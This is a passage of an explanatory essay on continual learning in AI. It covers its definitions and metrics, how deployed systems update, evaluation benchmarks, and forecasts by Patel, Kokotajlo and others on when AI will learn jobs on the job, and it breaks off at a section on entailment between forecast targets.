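Many forecasters name continual learning as the main ability that systems such as GPT-6 Astra still lack. The term originally had a precise meaning in laboratory research, where a neural network learned several tasks one after another and researchers checked whether it could still do the earlier ones. People now also apply it to assistants that remember a user's preferences, coding models that a company retrains every few hours, and machines that would learn a job the way a new employee does. The field is also called "lifelong learning" or "incremental learning" (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*).

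### Learning one task after another

Suppose a network is trained to recognise birds, then flowers. Training on flowers adjusts the weights to reduce errors on pictures of flowers. The same weights store what the network learned about birds, and ordinary training does nothing to protect it. The network may therefore lose much of its ability to recognise birds, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but learning to recognise flowers doesn't normally make them much worse at recognising birds.

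Developers can avoid the problem by training on the old and new pictures together, but they must keep all the old data, and the work grows with every task. Methods that avoid retraining from scratch exist mainly in small experiments. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers have worked on continual learning for decades without approaching the scale of a commercial product, and that some evidence suggests forgetting is worse in larger language models.

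The difficulty also depends on what the network knows about the question when someone tests it. Suppose it has learned handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. There are three standard settings:

- In the task-incremental setting, the tester says which pair the digit comes from. Shown a 3, the network only has to choose between 2 and 3.
- In the domain-incremental setting, the tester doesn't name the pair, but asks the same question about all of them, such as whether the digit is odd or even.
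- In the class-incremental setting, the tester doesn't name the pair, and the network has to choose among all six digits.

Class-incremental tests are usually the hardest, because the network has to distinguish a 1 from a 4 without having trained on them together. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that most surveys of continual learning from labelled examples had concentrated on the task-incremental setting, where the network is told which task each test example belongs to. An office assistant rarely gets that information with an email.

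### Average final accuracy and backward transfer

To measure forgetting, researchers test the network on the tasks it has learned so far after each round of training. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be its accuracy on task *j* just after it has trained on task *i*. With *n* tasks, the average final accuracy is:

*A* = (*R*(*n*, 1) + *R*(*n*, 2) + … + *R*(*n*, *n*)) / *n*

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the moment the network learned it and the end of training:

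*B* = the sum of (*R*(*n*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*)) for *j* from 1 to *n* − 1, divided by *n* − 1

Here are invented results for the network that learned birds, flowers and cars.

| After training on | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on flowers | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 95% | – | – |
| Flowers | 70% | 92% | – |
| Cars | 50% | 74% | 90% |

The average final accuracy is (50 + 74 + 90) / 3, or about 71%. Accuracy fell by 45 points on birds and 18 on flowers, so backward transfer is −31.5 points. It would be positive if later lessons had improved the earlier skills, as learning Italian might improve someone's Spanish.

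A second network, with most of its weights locked after the first task, might finish with 95% on birds, 65% on flowers and 54% on cars, which also averages 71%. If it never did any better on flowers, its backward transfer is zero, which looks excellent, but it has hardly learned anything new. Networks can also lose their ability to learn after long training even when no weights are locked, a problem known as loss of plasticity. A fair test therefore has to report how well the network learned each task as well as how much it forgot.

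Neither formula gives a system a higher score for learning its tenth task faster than its first. Researchers measure this improvement separately, as forward transfer, and it is a large part of what employers mean by experience.

The formulas also assume that forgetting is always bad. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) challenges the common assumption that a lifelong learner should end up close to a network trained on every task at once. A tax adviser loses little by forgetting rules that Parliament repealed decades ago, but forgetting them would lower her score on a test that weights every past task equally. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the separate requirements with one objective, which is to earn the highest average reward over an unlimited future with a given amount of computing. Under that objective,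 forgetting harms an agent only if it lowers later rewards, and it may even help by freeing memory.

### Agents that never stop learning

In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions pay. An agent that has mastered a board game can stop learning. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". They make this precise in several steps:

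1. A history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. An agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history.
2. The designer chooses a set of agents to search through, called the basis. It might contain every possible setting of the weights in a particular network.
3. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new experience, so learning is a search through the basis.
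4. If the agent could reach a point after which it behaves like one member of the basis forever, its search can stop. If it could never reach such a point, it is a continual learning agent.
5. The problem is continual if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a grid of walls and rewards. At each step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the layout switches to another in a set of ten, and the agent is not told. Over 250 runs, they found that a learner that always adjusted at the same rate earned more than one whose adjustments shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising.

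The definition leaves out most of what a forecaster would want to know, including any measure of how fast an agent learns or how much experience it needs. An agent that switched endlessly between bad strategies would count as a continual learning agent, although it would not be among the best agents for any sensible problem. Abel and colleagues leave catastrophic forgetting, loss of plasticity and in-context learning to future work.

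The same agent can also count as a continual learner relative to one basis but not another. Abel and colleagues reply that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because designers can only search through networks that they have the resources to build. This argument works well for a single network learning from rewards. It is less helpful for a language model with a notebook, because the designer could reasonably treat the notes either as part of the agent's policy or as something the agent reads.

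Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the definition to commercial systems. A draughts program that has provably solved the game has nothing more to learn, but Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers does, because each match moves a driver across the city and so changes the next decision. In 2021 Lyft deployed a version that kept learning from completed rides, and its engineers credited it with more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Behdin and colleagues argue that any deployed agent should keep learning if it can't find a perfect strategy but gets a reliable signal of its performance.

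### Persistent updates during deployment

Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offer a definition for agents built on language models. An agent is a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". This is more or less a yes-or-no condition. It is an effective continual learner to the extent that it:

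- updates constantly
- gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates
- does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

An agent that saved one note a year would meet the basic condition but do badly on the first degree of effectiveness. An agent that changed its weights after every conversation but needed a thousand corrections to learn a client's name would do badly on the second. Abel and colleagues' definition cannot distinguish either agent from a good learner.

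Persistence is a matter of degree. If an agent's next session starts with an empty context, the agent has gone back to its earlier state. Catastrophic forgetting is a different failure, in which a new update damages something the agent could already do. Subramani and colleagues count learning within a very long context as continual learning, but as a weaker form than weight changes that last indefinitely. Their definition does not require weight changes, which suits current practice. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

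### Five places an update can live

Subramani and colleagues list five parts of an agent that can change after release: the weights, the context, an external memory, the surrounding program and the tools.

Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is an example of learning in the weights. According to Behdin and colleagues, it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Each cycle of releasing a new version, collecting data from its use and updating the model again takes one and a half to two hours. The cycle is short partly because the training method needs data from the current version of the model. Cursor reported that the method led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

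Astra, for example, kept what it learned while playing each ARC-AGI-3 game in its context, so that learning lasts only as long as the harness preserves it. Subramani and colleagues think language models handle large amounts of interrelated material in their context badly, so they expect some kinds of learning to need changes to the weights.

An external memory remains after the context is gone. Coding agents such as Claude Code can keep a file named CLAUDE.md, which might record that a project's tests fail unless a certain program is running. The agent reads the file in later sessions. If a memory is too large to read at once, the agent also has to find the right note when it needs it.

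The scaffold, the program surrounding the model, controls when the model plans, acts and checks its work. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a research prototype from 2025, edits its own scaffold and keeps changes that raise its scores on a set of tests. An agent can also make new tools, such as the programs that Astra wrote for one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. These would be lasting updates if Astra could keep them for later games, but a faulty tool would then keep causing problems.

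### Three systems, eight verdicts

Three systems show how much the definitions disagree. One is an assistant with frozen weights that writes notes about its clients and reads them before each session. Another is a service, modelled on Cursor Tab, that retrains its model every few hours on data from all its users and gives everyone the same new version. The third is a personal assistant whose weights change each night in response to one user's corrections.

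The comparison includes three more definitions. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, defines continual learning most broadly, including any mechanism that lets a system's behaviour adapt after release, from in-context learning and memory features to changes in the weights. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a model that updates its behaviour as it receives new observations, without retraining from scratch. Henning's definition in *Continual Learning* requires a system to generalise from experience as well as store it. The verdicts below come from applying each definition's wording to the three systems.

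| Definition | Frozen model with notes | Retraining on pooled data | Weights adapted to one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic task sequence | Outside its scope, since no training takes place | Yes | Yes |
| *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*: steady growth of increasingly complex behaviour | Only if the notes build up new skills | Only if new skills build on old ones | Only if new skills build on old ones |
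| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the basis | Yes, for the service as a whole | Yes, if it never settles |
| *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | A score, with no pass mark | A score, with no pass mark | A score, with no pass mark |
| Subramani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oxford AIGI | Unclear, since the model stays the same but the product behaves differently | Yes, if training continues from the old weights | Yes |
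| *Continual Learning* | No, if it only stores facts | Yes, if it generalises | Yes, if it generalises |

The frozen model with notes causes the most disagreement. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, the same assistant may or may not be a continual learner, depending on how the basis is chosen. If the basis contains every possible setting of the weights and treats the notes as part of what the model reads, the agent is not a continual learner, because its weights never change and it has been a single member of the basis from its first day. If each member of the basis is instead a setting of the weights together with a fixed set of notes, every useful new note moves the agent to a different member, and it keeps learning for as long as new notes keep changing its behaviour.

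Some researchers would not count storing and retrieving facts as continual learning. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong essay, a reader described an agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up later. The author replied that this was definitely not "real" continual learning.

A favourite colour is an easy case because it is only a fact. Notes can also contain lessons, such as "agree the payment date before offering this client a discount", and an assistant that applied this lesson to new clients would be doing some of what Henning asks for. But a model may be unable to follow good advice if its weights don't already contain the necessary skill, just as a person can write down everything her ski instructor says and still fall over.

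Pooled retraining satisfies most of the definitions but would disappoint many employers. A service that receives 400 million requests a day gets about 33 million in each two-hour cycle. If one programmer makes 300 of them and the AI company trains on them all, her work is about one part in 110,000 of the new data. The service will learn what programmers in general accept, but probably not that her company avoids a particular software library. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the learner is the whole service rather than her copy, because a change caused by other people's requests is not a response to her copy's history.

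*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a similar objection to a slower arrangement, in which a company would train a new model every month on its coding agent's successful sessions. Behdin and colleagues do count periodic retraining as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain, but not if engineers have to step in. How often the company retrains also matters. Oxford AIGI writes that a model isn't learning while users are talking to it, which is true of Cursor Tab between two updates but misleading over a whole day that includes updates.

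The assistant with personal weights comes closest to meeting every definition, yet it could be the worst of the three at its job. It has to learn from very few examples, and a single careless correction could damage its existing skills. Its developer would also have to test a different model for every customer. We can't tell from the yes-or-no verdicts whether it learns as well as a person, which is what Patel means by learning on the job. A forecaster who uses Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition has to say that continual learning already exists, while one who requires personal weights can call it mostly a research project.

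### The UK institute's indicator

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats continual learning after deployment as one of eight indicators of progress towards AGI, by which it means AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues identify these indicators in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, drawing on interviews, published research and a workshop. Their assessment describes AI as of September 2025.

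AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary from October 2025, describes continual learning as models continuing to improve after deployment by gaining real-world experience. This is stricter than requiring lasting updates, because an agent can change every day without improving. AISI adds that current systems arguably have no natural way to improve in this way autonomously. A file of instructions that the user has to maintain would therefore not qualify.

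AISI discusses continual learning as part of adaptability and describes two possible ways to achieve it. Developers could enlarge the context or use it better, or they could find fast and efficient ways to adapt the weights. AISI does not say that both are necessary. Some of the experts it interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. However, AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough for AGI, so we can't tell from their answers how common either opinion is among researchers.

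AISI suggests watching two kinds of evidence. The first is scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, existing tests of how well a model uses information from long conversations. Good scores would show progress on memory, which is only part of continual learning. The second is progress in techniques such as Self-Adapting Language Models, in which a model helps produce the training that changes its own weights. AISI would give this more weight if such techniques moved from laboratory demonstrations into ordinary products. Cursor Tab shows that frequent weight updates can work commercially, but it is a weak example of the second kind of evidence because the updates use pooled data and follow a process designed by the company.

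### Measuring improvement in agents

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) test improvement more directly in *Continual Learning Bench*. They argue that no high-quality benchmark for measuring improvement existed before theirs. Behdin and colleagues likewise call the shortage of benchmarks one of the main barriers to research on continual reinforcement learning.

*Continual Learning Bench* covers software engineering, signal processing, disease outbreak forecasting, database queries, strategic games and demand forecasting. Within each field, the tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of the code in software or the opponent's strategy in games, that an agent can discover only by working through them. The agent can use what it discovered only if it remembers earlier tasks. The tasks therefore resemble learning a new job more than a test of simple recall.

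A high score could come from a model that was already good at the tasks, so Asawa and colleagues measure the gain from experience separately from prior ability. The simplest version subtracts an agent's score without experience from its score with it. If one agent goes from 80 to 82 and another from 50 to 65, the first still scores higher, but the second has learned far more. Gains are harder to interpret near the top of the scale, because an agent that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most five points.

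The agents in the study had plenty of room to improve. They often gave too much weight to what they had just seen, and they failed to reuse what they had learned on earlier tasks. Dedicated memory systems didn't solve these problems. Agents that simply kept earlier material in their context did better than those with special software to manage it.

This result suggests that agents need more than a better way to store information. One possible explanation is that a memory system has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. But the study dates from June 2026, before Astra's release, and Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's harness suggests that better context handling can make a large difference. Rerunning the benchmark would be worthwhile before applying its findings to the newest agents.

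Even a good measure of gain compares an agent at only a few moments, so it could miss an assistant that improves for a month and then picks up bad habits from a careless user. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should therefore study a system's whole development instead of testing it once at release. They propose two stages. Before release, evaluators would give copies of the system different experiences in a controlled setting and observe how each copy changed. After release, they would forecast how the system's behaviour would develop and watch for undesirable changes. To test a claim that AI learns a job as well as a person does over six months, evaluators would need to give the copies close to six months of realistic work and compare them with human beginners doing the same work.

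## When AI will learn on the job: the forecasts of Patel, Kokotajlo and others

Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 forecast of continual learning also includes a six-month trial. Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His example was an AI video editor. After six months of work, it would have to understand his preferences, his channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

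An AI that edited video very well on its first day but was no better six months later would not meet this target. The word "any" also makes the target strict, because the date is when AI can learn the last white-collar job, which may be long after it can learn video editing.

Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, find clips for social media and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and rewriting their instructions never made them improve the way his human editors had. He compares the process to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after her first mistake and handing the next student a page of notes. A model could pick up his style once he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summarizing the session didn't solve the problem.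 The coding agent Claude Code often undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel concluded that the lack of continual learning keeps AI from doing whole jobs, which makes his timelines longer. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on each one. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner as Patel and the biologist said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argued that each laboratory prepares slides differently and that the biologist's next small task would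 need another round of training, whereas a human assistant would need only an explanation.

Patel's experience with podcasting is limited evidence about the whole economy. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also expected dramatic change by about 2032, replied that simple additional training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that no company had made this easy for users. He thought most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. In software, for instance, the agents of 2025 could not match what a person could do in three hours, usually because they became confused.

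Patel's estimate of 2032 was the median of a very wide distribution. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought this growth could not continue beyond 2030. He therefore expected the chance of AGI in any given year to fall sharply after that. He thought the world might still look fairly normal in the 2040s if the breakthroughs did not come this decade.

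### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo replied that he gave the same milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He and Patel agreed about most of what would come before it. Patel had also given a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes as well as a manager could in a week, including finding missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Kokotajlo thought this was roughly as difficult to achieve as his superhuman coder, which he expected in early 2028. Patel expected AI to be able to learn on the job about four years later, while Kokotajlo expected it less than a year later.

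They were forecasting the same event, so different definitions can't explain the gap. Kokotajlo expected automated coding and then automated research to speed up progress so much that a learning method that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive in 2028. From early 2028 to the end of 2032 is almost five years of research at the ordinary pace. To fit that into the rest of 2028, research would have to go at least five times as fast on average.

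This comparison can be updated using METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose Patel's date meant the end of 2032 at the historical pace, and all the relevant research has gone at a constant, faster pace since METR's report in early November 2026.

| Pace compared with the historical rate | Date for Patel's milestone |
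|---|---|
| 1 times | End of 2032 |
| 1.3 times | August 2031 |
| 2 times | December 2029 |
| 3 times | November 2028 |

METR's range covers most of the four years between Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. But METR studied a single company's overall progress, and research on learning may be speeding up less than other work. Kokotajlo, however, expects the pace to keep rising, which would make all these dates earlier. The acceleration surprised some well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

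The technology writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam and METR could both be right, since AI could double a company's pace through thousands of short tasks without managing a long one. But Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI taking over research, which requires managing long tasks. Research may also become harder as it advances. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

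### How Patel changed his mind

In December 2025 Patel rejected Kokotajlo's argument. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning might need another five to ten years of progress. A commenter who apparently co-wrote *AI 2027* replied that the automated researchers wouldn't need human-level learning themselves. They would only have to speed up ordinary research, which could compress five to fifteen years of work into one to three.

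Eleven months later, Patel had come to share this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His reasons for the change included METR's report and AI's rapid progress in mathematics. AI had solved famous problems but had not shown that it could generate deep questions of its own. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces a better model, which they can test by running it.

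His opinion of current systems has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, but now expects automated research to produce them. The best video editors learn their clients' tastes, so his new forecast implies that AI will meet his old target by 2030 instead of 2032.

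Kokotajlo's date may have moved earlier too. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo said in late November that AI was slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027. He expected AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" relatively quickly afterwards, leaving systems that could learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. That suggests he expected Patel's milestone by the end of 2028.

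Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts now differ by perhaps two years. The larger disagreement is with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who took part in the same discussion. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Like Patel in 2025, Erdil doubts that automated research will speed itself up enough to fit a decade of progress into months. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

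Testing could also limit how much research speeds up. If researchers judge an AI editor by what it has learned after six months, each full trial takes six months. Patel pointed out in the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI improves fastest at tasks it can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. A company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software, but it can't rerun an election or a court case.

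Automated researchers could get around this problem by developing a learning method on tasks that are easy to repeat. Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Success at games may not carry over to office work, though. With OpenAI's memory software, Astra already learns the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people do, yet Patel doesn't think GPT-6 can do his editor's job. Researchers could also replay recordings of real work, but a recording can't show how a client would have reacted to a different edit.

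### What other forecasters would count as success

Most other public forecasts are for easier or vaguer targets than Patel's. The table includes two opinions without a date, from people who think existing methods already work or soon will.

| Forecaster | What would count as success | When |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi, February 2026 | Skills and context that are "plenty good enough" | Clear within the year |
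| Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, February 2026 | Applying lessons from old projects to new ones | Already happening |
| Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher | Long context, a file of feedback and a set of skills | No date |
| Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, August 2025 | Memory that starts to seem magical | By about February 2027 |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, December 2025 | A "satisfying" solution | 2026 |
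| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, October 2025 | Agents without several weaknesses, including this one | About a decade |

Zvi, Ball, Paleka and Lambert think that a model with fixed weights can learn enough from what it reads. In Paleka's version, the agent saves all useful feedback to a file. When a section of the file grows long, it becomes a "skill", a separate set of instructions that the agent opens when a task requires it. Ball described Claude Opus 4.6 remembering that a data tool had caused trouble in an unrelated project two months earlier, and planning around the problem. He saw no reason not to call this a kind of learning on the job.

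Another argument for keeping the lessons outside the weights is practical. AI companies release new models every few months, and a customer who had trained one model on her own work would have to repeat the training or keep using the old one. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Zvi asks what would happen to such learning when the model resets every two months. If the lessons were in a file of notes, the customer could give it to the next model.

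In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person sees and hears about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a model would have to read roughly two million words to replace six months of experience at 40 hours a week, not counting the footage that a video editor has to watch. Patel accepts that future models might hold that much in their context, but he doubts that they would use it well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told him that models can get worse at long contexts if they were trained on short ones. Patel also thinks it wasteful for companies to use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users without the model learning from those interactions.

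Experience in 2026 supports Ball more than it supports Zvi or Lambert. Ball needed only one good example, and his came from software, where most of the relevant history already exists as text. But in August *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reported that agents still struggled to learn users' preferences or to learn from rare events. Claude's memory system, for example, regularly added irrelevant remarks, such as how a question about fruit flies related to the user's job search. Two months earlier, Asawa and colleagues found that agents often failed to reuse what they had learned on previous tasks. Zvi's prediction could still come true if "within the year" runs to February 2027, but by late November it was not clear that skills and context were good enough.

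Transformer reported in January that Douglas's forecast had led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others did not. With a month of 2026 left, the forecast looks wrong by Patel's definition of learning. Nobody can score it properly, because there is no agreed test for what counts as "satisfying," the word Douglas used. If he meant useful memory for coding agents, he could reasonably claim he was right.

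Dwarkesh Podcast published Patel's interview with Karpathy under the title "AGI is still a decade away", and many people now quote it as a forecast of AGI. Karpathy's remark was much narrower and concerned agents such as Claude and Codex. He said that they were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not use computers well and lacked continual learning, and that working through all these problems would take about a decade. AGI would presumably need to do everything a good agent can, so the remark suggests that AGI will not come much sooner. It doesn't mean that AGI will arrive when the decade ends, or that continual learning alone will take ten years.

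One year is too short to confirm or refute a forecast that runs to about 2035, but some items on Karpathy's list have improved quickly. Astra did fairly well on a demanding test of computer use, and systems that solve famous mathematical problems are hard to call "not intelligent enough". Karpathy's slow timetable still looks most plausible for continual learning.

### A survey with ten replies

Subramani and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers while writing their series on continual learning. Ten replied, and the team reports nine of the replies because one respondent asked them not to publish the answers. The five who agreed to be named were two doctoral students, a researcher at METR, one at Redwood Research, and an undergraduate who was also a research fellow there. All the questions were optional, and the team calls the survey "fairly low-effort".

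The survey defined an effective continual learner much as the finished series does: lasting updates, efficient learning and no catastrophic forgetting. The wording drew objections in two comments because it seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skills for itself. Anyone who read it that way was forecasting when AI would meet a harder target than the researchers intended.

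Seven people gave a probability that continual learners would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. This is very weak evidence about AI safety researchers in general. The sample was not random. Even if it had been, and exactly half of all AI safety researchers put the probability below 50%, a sample of seven would include five or more such people about 23% of the time.

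On each of the three forecasting questions, the respondents' highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Some of that gap may come from different interpretations of the question. One respondent who answered 40% said the figure would be about 65% if "widespread" were replaced with "working prototypes" that companies could not yet deploy broadly because of cost, reliability or security. That 25-point difference is more than a third of the gap between the highest and lowest answers.

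Other comments also show how differently people understood the question. One respondent expected continual learning to take ten to fifteen years. Another thought it might be much closer than the researchers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a great deal through code and skill files. Someone who counts those files as continual learning could think it is almost here, while someone who expects an AI to learn a job as a person does could see no sign of it at the same company. A third thought the definition wasn't rigorous enough to make a prediction.

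### Whether human-level AI has to wait for it

Subramani and colleagues also asked whether the first transformative AI, which they defined as AI that could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or account for more than half of the world's wages, would be a continual learner. Four of the six who answered thought this more likely than not, and three of them gave it more than 70%. The other two gave it 50% or less, so they thought it at least as likely that AI would first reach this level without continual learning.

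A forecaster's date for human-level AI depends on this question. Suppose she expects AI's other abilities to reach human level at the end of 2028. She thinks that at the ordinary pace of research, AI would not be able to learn on the job until the end of 2032, but she expects AI to take over that research at the end of 2027.

| Her view of learning on the job | When AI can learn on the job | When AI reaches human level |
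|---|---|---|
| Necessary, and progress continues at the ordinary pace | 2032 | 2032 |
| Useful but unnecessary, at the ordinary pace | 2032 | 2028 |
| Necessary, but automated research solves it within a year | 2028 | 2028 |

The last two views give the same date for human-level AI but differ on how well it will learn on the job. In one, offices in 2029 use many capable systems that need careful notes and never quite learn how the company works. In the other, an AI that starts work in January knows the company well by July.

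In 2025 Patel held the first view. The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also consider continual learning essential. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulation, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, but he also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", so he can consider continual learning essential without forecasting a distant date. The two have founded a company to build such agents, so they have an interest in both claims.

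Amodei is closer to the second view. According to Zvi's summary of the February interview, Amodei thought the difference between how humans and language models learn was a real puzzle but probably didn't matter. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected in-context learning to serve some of the functions of human long-term memory.

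Kokotajlo holds the third view, and Patel now shares it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the sequence they have in mind. AI first automates AI research, where computers can check much of the work, and then develops a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. After that, it needs only a little real-world data to learn each new field. According to the article, though, such efficiency will probably require new paradigms, which automated researchers may find harder to produce than improvements to existing methods.

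Greenblatt also expected automated research to come before AI that learns as efficiently as the best people. He put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, each equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. On this argument, an AI that could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation would not stay at human level for long, because companies would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman.

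AI might also learn jobs well without learning efficiently. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens, or pieces of words, by adulthood, and that leading models train on at least 50,000 times as many. The commenter on his December essay suggested that an AI company's agents could make up for this by collecting data together. Even if they needed a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once and might master a new job sooner than a human beginner. The commenter admitted that this would not work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars. It would not help much with Patel's video editor either, because the editor can learn what Patel and his audience like from only one channel.

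## How to compare forecasts with different targets

Patel and Kokotajlo could compare their dates directly because Kokotajlo answered the question Patel had asked. Most forecasters choose their own targets, and Zvi observed in November 2026 that people discussing AI timelines are often talking about different things. Readers have to work out how two targets are related before deciding whether the forecasters disagree. The table lists thirteen targets, with the date of each forecast in brackets.

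| Target | Human comparator | Tasks | Physical work | Learning | Stage | Judge | Conditions | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | All | Yes | Not mentioned | Capability | None | No major disruption to science | 2042 (Dec 2024) |
| FAOL | Human workers | All occupations | Yes | Not mentioned | Capability | None | None | 2098 (Dec 2024) |
| Metaculus, weak | Typical graduate | Four tests | No | One video game | Capability, made public | Author and two experts, if disputed | None | Sept 2027 (Oct 2026) |
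| Metaculus, strong | At least some humans | Four tests | One model car | Not mentioned | Capability, made public | Author and two experts, if disputed | None | Nov 2030 (Oct 2026) |
| LEAP panel's AGI | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of desk tasks in every desk occupation | No | Not mentioned | Deployment | Majority of the panel | Happens before 2100 | 2050 (May 2026) |
| Automated coder | A company's coders | Coding | No | Not mentioned | Capability | None | Unclear before August 2026 | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 (April 2026) |
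| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researchers | AI research | No | Not mentioned | Capability | None | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 (Nov 2026) |
| TED-AI | The best experts | Nearly all cognitive tasks | No | New skills | Capability | None | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 (Nov 2026) |
| 95% on *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | No | Memory over days | Capability | The evaluator | None | End of 2028 (2025) |
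| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical person | What most people can do mentally | No | Not mentioned | Capability | Testers, over months | None | 65% chance by 2028 (Nov 2026) |
| Patel's on-the-job learner | Human employee | Any white-collar job | No | As fast as a person | Capability | None | None | 2030 or sooner, by implication (Nov 2026) |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | None | Keeping itself running | Yes | Not mentioned | Deployment | None | None | Early 2036 at the latest (Jan 2026) |
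| Ord's transformative AI | None | Defined by power and effects | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Capability and effects | None | None | 2038 (2026) |

Most of these targets compare AI with people and leave out physical work. They differ most in the range of tasks, from one company's coding to every occupation in the economy. Only Patel's target requires AI to learn a job as a person does. For eight of the thirteen, nobody is responsible for judging whether AI has reached them. Harder targets don't always have later forecast dates. HLMI includes all physical work, yet its median date is eight years earlier than that for the LEAP panel's AGI, which includes none.

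### Entailment: when one target requires another

If AI cannot reach target A without also reaching target B, then for any date *t*:

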